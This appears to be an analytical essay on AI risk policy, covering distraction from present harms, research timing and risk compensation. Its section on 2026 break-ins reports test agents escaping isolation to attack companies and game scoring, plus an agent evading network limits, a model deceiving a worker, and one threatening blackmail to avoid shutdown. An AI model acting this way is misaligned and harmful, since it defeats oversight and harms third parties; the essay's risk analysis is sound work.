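One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present dangers, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the result. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

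Reading about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not lower their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, which if anything rose slightly. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so about three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the result just missed significance. In the larger third experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, probably by chance. So a small effect on perceived impact is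 possible, but the evidence for it is poor.

None of these three measures makes participants choose between the two kinds of risk. A participant can rate both nine out of ten, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on one cannot spend it on the other. The experiments also tested the effects of a few minutes of reading, whereas critics worry about years of news coverage and about the people who decide what to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and makes a similar point, that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. The experiments on carbon removal had the same limitation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

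Swoboda and colleagues draw on some older evidence from outside the laboratory. Grunewald looked for signs of distraction from present harms in 2023, after a spring in which AI extinction was constantly in the news. He examined policy, internet searches, the online followings of people who campaign on present harms, and grants to their organisations, and he drew a comparison with environmental campaigning.

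Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after that spring, and several of the campaigners gained followers faster than before. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk appeared to slightly reduce searches about copyright and to increase searches for one group that campaigns against algorithmic bias, but it had no clear effect on most topics. The model assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search. That is unlikely, because a big news story about AI could increase both at once, which would hide any distraction from present harms.

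### Money

Grunewald's evidence on funding came from two large American foundations. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. That November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

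This makes it unlikely that donors abandoned such work in 2023. A smaller effect is still possible, because the foundations might otherwise have given more and may have planned the grants before the headlines appeared. The figures are also three years old and cover one good year for a few organisations, so they cannot show what has happened since.

Funding for work on catastrophic risk reduces funding for work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there. A donor who gives to alignment research because he fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research rather than to a campaign against biased hiring software, in which case the campaign loses nothing. But when a public research council has a fixed budget for "AI risk", each grant for one kind of work leaves less for the other. Testing the distraction claim would require following such budgets over several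 years to see whether grants on present harms fell when grants on catastrophic risk rose.

### Political effort

The critics' best example is the British summit on AI safety in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered present threats to both democracy and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Organisers of environmental summits make a similar choice when they schedule discussions of climate change instead of litter. This is a reasonable defence of one summit, as long as the other bodies do deal with present harms.

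National policy differed in the same period. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems.

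More recent laws also don't show a simple trade-off between acting on present harms and acting on catastrophic risk, since American lawmakers did both within months of each other in 2025. The federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. California's governor, who had vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, signed a narrower one the following year.

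*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a new European Union law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material from December 2026, but postpones the duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and lending, to December 2027 and August 2028. People who could have benefited from those duties will have to wait. The main official reason was that technical standards were not ready, and companies had complained about the burden. Fear of superintelligence does not explain the delay, and campaigners who blame it may be overlooking more important opposition from companies.

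None of this shows how legislators would have used their time if nobody had mentioned extinction. On present evidence, the distraction claim is probably false for the general public and unproven for donors. In politics, it is plausible in particular cases, such as the British summit, but does not describe the overall pattern of legislation.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can lead to existential risks, whereas the dispute depends on treating the two as separate. In the usual scenario, which she calls *decisive* risk, a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In her alternative, *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

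Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. A government that nobody trusts, for instance, will struggle to organise a response to a cyberattack.

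Present harms accumulate only if damage outpaces recovery. Imagine a society with 100 points of resilience that loses ten points to AI-related disruption each year and regains eight. After 20 years it has 60 points left. At the start, a shock that costs 70 points would have left it with 30, but now the same shock would destroy it. If the society cut the yearly damage from ten points to eight, the decline would stop. Fairly modest work on deepfakes, fraud and surveillance could then prevent a catastrophe. If the society recovered all ten points each year anyway, nothing would accumulate, and the same work would be worth doing only for its immediate benefits.

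Nobody knows which of these is closer to reality. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out. It also includes engineered pathogens and the loss of 40% of jobs, which would be enormous dangers by themselves, so it doesn't show that biased software and fake images alone could make civilisation collapse. A collapse would have to be permanent to count as existential, and societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues.

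*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more cautious claim that present AI harms may worsen other existential risks, even if they could never end civilisation by themselves. For instance, if misinformation stopped people from trusting health officials, a pandemic could kill more people. This is easier to believe than the claim that accumulated harms could cause a complete collapse, but the paper is meant only as a first step and does not estimate the size of the effect.

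Experts' main concerns also span the two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. All three already cause harm on some scale and could cause much more. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, and even the leading concern was far from a consensus.

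### Measures for one aim or both

Some measures reduce present harms and also prepare for catastrophes, though often only if somebody designs them for both.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against future catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people, and how often | Reveals near misses before a worse failure |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Encourages caution, but only up to what a company can pay |
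| Independent audits | Find bias, privacy failures and missing safeguards | Can test for dangerous abilities and weak containment |
| Laws against sexual deepfakes | Punish offenders and help to remove images | Little or none |
| A right to appeal to a person | Would have helped Robodebt's victims | Little or none |
| Research on detecting hidden objectives in AI | Some, if today's systems deceive users | Could help developers avoid launching a misaligned superintelligence |
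| Limits on training the most powerful systems | Little, since small models can produce deepfakes | Give researchers more time |

Incident reporting serves both aims only if its rules cover actual and potential harm. A rule limited to actual harm would let companies stay silent about an AI system that escaped from a test and did no damage, while one limited to potential catastrophes would leave out harms such as false debts. The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards would let one system collect both.

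Liability works best when the damage is less than the company is worth. If a company worth $100 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most 1% of that amount, so they would have too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. Governments can partly correct this by fining companies for near misses, which again requires somebody to report them.

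Auditing a hiring system for equal treatment of men and women does not show whether the system would sabotage its successor. Audits for bias and for sabotage can share legal powers and access to the company's computers, but they need different tests and often different staff.

Some critics think ordinary safeguards against human carelessness and malice would be enough, so nobody needs to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They agree that such safeguards would reduce many serious risks, but reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. That seems right for audits at least, because an auditor can't test for a failure that nobody has thought of.

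### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2025 Brookings wrote that general intelligence seemed remote and that there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. It also described AI systems as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, but warned that developers might specify a task badly. A year later, AI agents broke into real organisations during tests.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose had been to learn how the test was scored. If so, the agents were pursuing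 a score, like the agent that circled a racetrack collecting points, but this time they harmed another company.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened during tests Anthropic had set up incorrectly, and that the earliest was in April. Malicious software from one of its models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

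Researchers had already seen GPT-4 pretend to be a person with poor eyesight so that a human worker would solve a security puzzle for it, and an Anthropic model had threatened in a test to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, as a precaution. So the companies knew that their systems might deceive people and were getting better at hacking, but some of their tests still allowed the systems to reach real targets.

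People also took time to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. In 2016 Schmidt dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues note that he has since become more worried. In July 2026 people did notice, and OpenAI could still contain its agents, but a faster or more destructive attack could have been over before anyone knew whose computers to turn off.

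OpenAI and Anthropic responded by tightening security and pausing some of their work, and OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood, investigate. A US senator opened an inquiry. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Later that month the White House and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training.

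These break-ins meet every premise of the argument for acting on present harms first. They have happened, the victims are known, companies can isolate and monitor their tests better, and outsiders can check whether they do. Someone who accepts that argument therefore has reason to make containing AI agents a high priority, whatever they believe about superintelligence. The break-ins do not show that AI is likely to kill everyone, and faulty test arrangements explain much of what went wrong. But a government that had waited until the danger was no longer speculative would have started preparing only after the first companies had been attacked.

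## Why safety research can matter without being relied on

Preparing for a danger before it has hurt anyone often means paying for research that may prove useless. Defenders of safety research think such research can still be worth the money. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Research takes years, so it has to start before anyone is certain of needing the result.
2. A result gives people choices later that they would not otherwise have.
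3. Research can show whether a solution is possible, which is useful even when the answer is no.
4. A modest chance of preventing a very large loss can justify the cost.
5. So it can be right to fund research on a solution without leaving any available measure undone because of it.

Someone who opposes relying on future AI can accept every step of this argument, because the official still builds her drains. But the premises don't determine which research to fund, how early to fund it, or how much to spend.

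### Vaccines and an asteroid

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, so the immune system learns to recognise it. Vaccines usually take years to develop, but human trials of these began within a couple of months of the release of the virus's genome, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. Regulators authorised the first ones for emergency use after about a year. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* reports that efficacy in the large trials was 95% for Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine and 94.1% for Moderna's.

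*Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces this speed to decades of research on stabilising mRNA and on the tiny fat droplets that carry it into cells. The vaccines' designers also borrowed a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein from research on MERS, a related disease. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* recounts that BioNTech and Moderna had each spent about ten years on research without a product on the market, and BioNTech lost about €180 million in 2019 alone. Their investors could not have known that a coronavirus pandemic was coming.

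While the trials ran, most governments restricted gatherings and told sick people to stay at home. They were treating the vaccines more as insurance, in the sense used earlier, than as something to rely on. This case is easy to remember because it ended well, but researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still do not have one. Success does not guarantee further support, either. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warn that increased scrutiny of American funding for RNA vaccines could threaten decades of progress.

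NASA's asteroid test is a purer example, because nobody needed the result at the time. On 26 September 2022, the agency's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to anyone. The mission cost about $325 million. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit its companion, and the impact shortened this by about 32 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

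Nobody could have calculated precisely beforehand how much the impact would move Dimorphos. Debris flying off an asteroid gives it an extra push, and the size of that push depends on what the asteroid is made of. Astronomers later estimated that the total push was roughly two to five times what the spacecraft would have given by itself. If Dimorphos had barely moved, NASA would have known to look for another method while there was probably still time to find one.

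An asteroid has to be pushed years ahead because the push is so small. Changing its speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 3,200 km off course in ten years, ignoring the details of its orbit. That is about half the Earth's radius. In one year, the same change moves it only 320 km. A government that began developing the method after finding a dangerous asteroid might finish too late to use it.

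A deflection method is also useless against an asteroid nobody has found, so the test gave NASA no reason to stop searching the sky. Research has this advantage when its result works only alongside a measure taken now. The sealant for the dam would instead make the drains unnecessary, so an official who expects it will be tempted not to build them.

### What a "no" is worth

Suppose the official plans to replace the dam's wall in five years for $100 million, and a working sealant would do the job for $20 million. A laboratory offers to look for one for $5 million, with a 10% chance of success. The expected saving is 10% of $80 million, or $8 million, which is more than the research costs, so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. The research could give her the option of using a sealant without delaying the replacement, which goes ahead as planned if no sealant is found.

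Proof that a solution won't work can be especially useful to someone who is relying on it. In an earlier example, the official had to give up on the sealant by year nine to leave time for buttresses. If chemists proved in year three that no sealant could bond with her kind of concrete, she would start on the buttresses with six years to spare.

Failed research seldom gives such a clear answer. A laboratory that finds nothing in five years has not shown that there is nothing to find, and its staff have an obvious reason to ask for more time. The third premise is therefore strongest when researchers say in advance which results would make them stop. NASA could do this because it could measure success by timing an orbit. Alignment researchers have no equally good measure, so after a disappointing decade people might still disagree about whether the problem was impossible to solve or just needed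 more work.

### Early work or later work

The first premise is that research must start early, but an early start can waste effort. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another part of AI, or another danger, mattered more. He calls this problem *nearsightedness*. People see a distant threat less clearly than a close one, so an hour of work on it tends to be more useful later.

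Four other effects favour early work. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. Early work can also bring in people and money, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has to proceed in stages, and extra staff cannot do a later stage before an earlier one. Ord was least sure about this last effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

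He concluded that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work that built up the field might be worth ten times as much. At the time, the median expert in a survey put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. His essay therefore supports starting early, but mainly on training people, building institutions and finding out which problems matter. He also saw a case for early technical research that helps with those aims, for example by showing whether a risk is credible.

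Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replies that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If it comes late, many people will have time to work on its dangers, but if it comes soon, only those already working on them can help.

His model assumes that when a problem might take one researcher ten years or ten thousand, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more year of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is the total researcher-years spent on the problem before the deadline, so the extra year adds ten times as much if r is 100 as if it is 1,000.

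To compare work aimed at AI arriving soon (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI arriving later (in the 50 years after that), he multiplies three ratios:

value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

In this formula, p is the probability of each case, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though they thought early AI much less likely.

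A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. It replaces the second and third ratios with the amount of past work on the later problem divided by the amount on the sooner one. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so under this model work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at sooner AI.

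Each ratio is based on guesses by five to eight people. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that people should pursue both kinds of work, perhaps doing more on early AI than they were. His early period runs to 2035, and many forecasters now think advanced AI is much more likely by then than his colleagues did.

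Ord has also moved towards early preparation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He warns governments against waiting until the date is clear, because by then only the bluntest responses will remain. But he thinks people who already work on the problem may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He put the chance of such AI arriving within five years at one in five, so a book that needed five years to have an effect would keep 80% of its value. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he agreed that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but still recommended a balanced portfolio.

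The 80% figure is only as reliable as the forecast. Someone who accepted the shortest timelines published in November 2026 might put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 80%, and the book would then keep only a fifth of its value.

### Small chances of preventing large losses

The fourth premise is easy to abuse. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, multiplying the loss by even a minute probability gives a large number, which people can use to justify funding almost any project. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the numbers used in such calculations are often wrong. One mistake, discussed earlier, is ignoring background risk. Another is neglecting how populations change, for instance by assuming that future generations will be as large as their environment could support.

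The remaining mistake is to treat a small change in humanity's total risk over a vast period as a small achievement. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another million centuries, the risk of extinction would have to average no more than about 0.0014% a century, so it is a large claim that a project would add one in a million to that chance.

These are good reasons to distrust arguments based on astronomical numbers, but the fourth premise doesn't depend on such numbers. It refers to a modest chance, and the laboratory's 10% chance of finding a sealant was enough to justify the research without counting anyone not yet born. The 10% does need a reason behind it, such as promising results on similar concrete, and wanting the calculation to favor the research is not such a reason.

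A single researcher's chance of making the difference may be tiny even if the whole field's is not. If 1,000 people together have a 2% chance of finding an alignment method in time, each adds about 0.002% on average. If they all refused to work because 0.002% is too small, the whole 2% would be lost. So a government deciding whether to fund a field should consider the field's chances. Whether to hire one more researcher is a separate question, because that person may add much less than the average.

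### Research that hastens the danger

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to align the models, and the same method helped turn awkward text generators into popular chatbots. Knowledge used for defence can also help attackers. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines a model that is allowed to write secure software but not to attack anyone. It notices an unknown flaw in a common software library and works around it, and the workaround shows a hacker where to look. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a method for steering an asteroid away from the Earth could, in theory, also steer one towards it.

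A project can speed up AI and still be worthwhile if it speeds up safety more. Suppose the remaining alignment work would take ten years and a dangerous system is eight years away, so safety is two years behind. A project that does a year's worth of the safety work and brings the system six months closer leaves nine years of work and seven and a half years to do it in, so safety is then one and a half years behind. If the project brought the system 18 months closer, safety would be two and a half years behind, and the project would not be worth doing.

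Nobody can estimate those months with much confidence, but researchers can often tell which projects are the worst. A method that mainly makes a model better at long tasks will interest every developer. A test that reveals when a model is lying has less commercial use, though developers may still train against it.

### Safer systems and earlier launches

Research can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose one in five systems of a certain kind is dangerous, and a new test passes every safe system but also half the dangerous ones. Out of 100 systems, 80 safe and ten dangerous ones pass, so a system that passes still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. If its developer wrongly believes the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, it will put that chance at about 2%. A developer willing to accept a 5% risk would have held back without the test, but now launches.

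Großmann cites experiments that make this mistake plausible. Models trained further on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's awareness of evaluation can make it look safer than it is. Other researchers found that monitoring became less reliable when AI agents had information about it. Researchers could help by building a better test, and by planting dangerous systems on purpose and publishing how many the test misses. Until someone has done that, a pass should not replace any other precaution.

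Even accurate reassurance can increase danger through *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because something has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. In Binder's launch model, a government that fears for its own survival accepts a transition risk of 9%, while the right limit for humanity is 1%. The government would therefore wait if a system carried a 15% risk. If somebody then published a technique that cut the risk to 8%, the government would launch at once, although the risk was still above the 1% limit. Binder concludes that spreading a safety technique may increase existential risk.

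Whether the technique makes humanity safer depends on what the government would have done without it. In the model, ordinary research would have lowered the risk to 9% in about five years, and the government would have launched then. The technique therefore leaves humanity slightly better off, although the government has used most of the benefit to launch sooner. But if countries would have used those five years to agree that nobody should launch until the risk was 1%, the technique has raised the risk they run from 1% to 8%.

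Keeping safety techniques secret would generally be a poor answer, because careful developers need them too. Governments could instead agree first on how much risk is acceptable, so that a new technique makes a launch safer without making it earlier. Reducing the threats that make a government desperate would also help, because in the model a less desperate government accepts less risk.

### The doomed climber

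Risk compensation requires somebody to respond badly to a safety measure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that some safety measures may be harmful even when nobody does. They describe a climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same four premises.

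1. *Certain Failure.* A safety failure will happen. In the case of AI, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting Worse.* The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. *Common Decency.* People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

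It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues, who published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, present this argument as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They do not apply it to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel does not lead to more dangerous scalpels, and they do not object to preparing an antiviral for a virus known to be coming.

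The argument depends mostly on Certain Failure. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of any failure from certainty to *p*, but makes any failure *k* times as bad. It reduces the expected damage as long as *pk* is less than 1. If later failures are ten times as bad, the measure has to bring the chance of failure below 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to be good enough, for three reasons. It always depends on fallible people and devices. Preventing harm takes precision that causing it doesn't. And if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, attack will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend similar doubts about alignment, including the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

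These reasons show that near-perfect safety would be very hard to achieve, but not that failure is certain on any timescale people care about. A 0.1% chance of failure each year means a 63% chance of failure over 1,000 years. Postponing a failure that long would also let people live through the centuries in between, a benefit that the climber's few extra feet don't capture. *k* also cannot grow forever if extinction is the worst outcome. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument would stop applying at a fatal height, but add that an AI might do worse than kill everyone.

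Also, unlike a fall, which ends the climb, a first AI disaster might not end AI development. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can protect only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be much larger. They reply that AI is less predictable, since an early disaster might frighten people into preventing a later one. That is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work for weeks and then continued after the break-ins of 2026, which killed nobody, but 10,000 deaths might produce a stronger reaction. Still, if the benefit of an early disaster is the lesson it teaches, research and reporting near misses are far better ways to learn it.

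Commenters on an online posting of the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues raised two quick objections. One asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion, which is unfair, though it does assume the most controversial part. Another said that the main safety measure many campaigners want is a pause or a halt. This is a better point, because stopping AI development is different from making it safer to continue. The paper mentions bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences.

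So the argument counts against research whose only effect is to keep a doomed project going a little longer, but not against research that might persuade people to stop. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI which seems safe may attract more money, which would bring a catastrophe closer.

### Neither solvable nor sufficient

Großmann's paper, from November 2026, makes three claims about alignment.

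Alignment is not well defined. A person's instructions, preferences and values can all differ, people disagree with one another, and AI may gradually change the values by which people judge it. Even with a fixed definition, no general solution exists. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently flexible system, whether it has a given non-trivial alignment property. Even a system that fails only once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

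The third claim is that aligning each system would not make society safe. In one experiment, developers had trained all the models to follow the same written principles, yet teams of AI agents produced less ethical solutions than single agents, though they achieved business goals better. Großmann also describes software that sends police where they have recorded crime. More police record more crime, so the software sends even more police, and this can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

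The second claim is less discouraging than it sounds. Computer scientists have also proved that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs will. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems can be solved under restricted conditions, and that alignment research gives useful insight into how models fail. Großmann objects to waiting for a complete solution that may never come while measures people already need go undone.

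That is an argument against relying on safety research, but in one respect it also supports doing the research. The impossibility proofs are a useful negative result because they give regulators a reason to reject a law that would let a company prove once that its system is aligned and never check again.

The third claim does reduce how much we should expect from research on individual systems. If half the danger comes from how systems interact with each other and with institutions, even a method that perfectly aligned every system would remove at most the other half.

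### A break-even test

Research also has to do more good than the harm it causes by weakening present measures. The following test uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Present measures, carried out in full, cut a risk by a fraction *m*. Research would cut what remains by a fraction *q* on average, allowing for the chance that it fails. For example, *q* is 20% if the research has a one-in-five chance of removing the remaining risk, or a two-in-five chance of halving it. But the promise of the research leads people to drop a fraction *d* of the present measures.

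If the risk starts at R, present measures alone leave R(1 − m). With the research, the measures cut only m(1 − d), and the remaining risk is

R × (1 − m + md) × (1 − q).

This is less than R(1 − m) only if

d < (1 − m)q / (m(1 − q)).

Suppose the risk starts at 10%, present measures cut it by 40% (*m*), and the research cuts what remains by 20% (*q*). Present measures alone leave a risk of 6%, and adding the research lowers it to 4.8% if nobody drops any of those measures. The research no longer lowers the overall risk once *d*, the share of the present measures' effect that is lost, reaches 37.5%. The weakened measures then leave 7.5%, and the research cuts that by a fifth, back to 6%. If people dropped every present measure, the risk would be 8%.

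| Cut from present measures (*m*) | Limit for *d* if research cuts 5% | Limit for *d* if research cuts 20% | Limit for *d* if research cuts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 100% | No limit |
| 40% | 8% | 37.5% | No limit |
| 80% | 1% | 6% | 25% |

Unpromising research can therefore do harm even if it displaces very little. With *m* at 40% and *q* at 5%, it raises the total risk if people drop more than about 8% of the present measures because of it. Research is also more dangerous where present measures work well, because dropping them adds more risk. Großmann's third claim matters here too. If a perfect alignment method would remove only half of the remaining danger, a 20% chance of finding one gives a *q* of 10%, and the share of present measures that people can drop without raising the total risk falls from 37.5% to about 17%.

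The evidence from carbon removal suggests that *d* is probably close to zero for the general public, but its value for governments and companies is unknown. This is mildly encouraging if *q* is 20%, but inconclusive if *q* is 5%.

The way an organisation announces research can change *d* without changing *q*. If an AI company presents a project that is unlikely to succeed as the coming solution to climate change, it makes delay more tempting without making the discovery more likely. It would do better to state the chance of failure, the earliest plausible date for success and the measures that should continue in the meantime. This matters most for the least promising projects, because their promoters may have the strongest reasons to exaggerate.

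Funders can also keep *d* low by paying for research from a separate budget, or by making a grant conditional on the recipient keeping its present safeguards. They can also favour research that depends on present measures, as asteroid deflection depends on finding asteroids. A company that would save money by dropping a safeguard should not be the one to decide that research has made the safeguard unnecessary.

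The test leaves out several things that could change the answer. It counts harm next year and harm in 20 years equally, although present measures usually start helping sooner. It also doesn't account for who suffers in the meantime, or for any danger that research adds. If research sped up AI development and this raised the remaining risk by 10%, a *q* of 20% would shrink to a net cut of 12%, and the limit for *d* would fall from 37.5% to about 20%. But research might also show that a danger is worse than people thought and lead them to strengthen present measures, which would make *d* negative.

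Above all, the test omits the cost of the research. If a flood would destroy $1 billion of property, lowering its probability from 6% to 4.8% is worth $12 million. Research that costs $20 million would be a waste even if nobody dropped any present measure. At $5 million it would be worthwhile, unless the same money could buy another buttress that lowered the probability to 4%.
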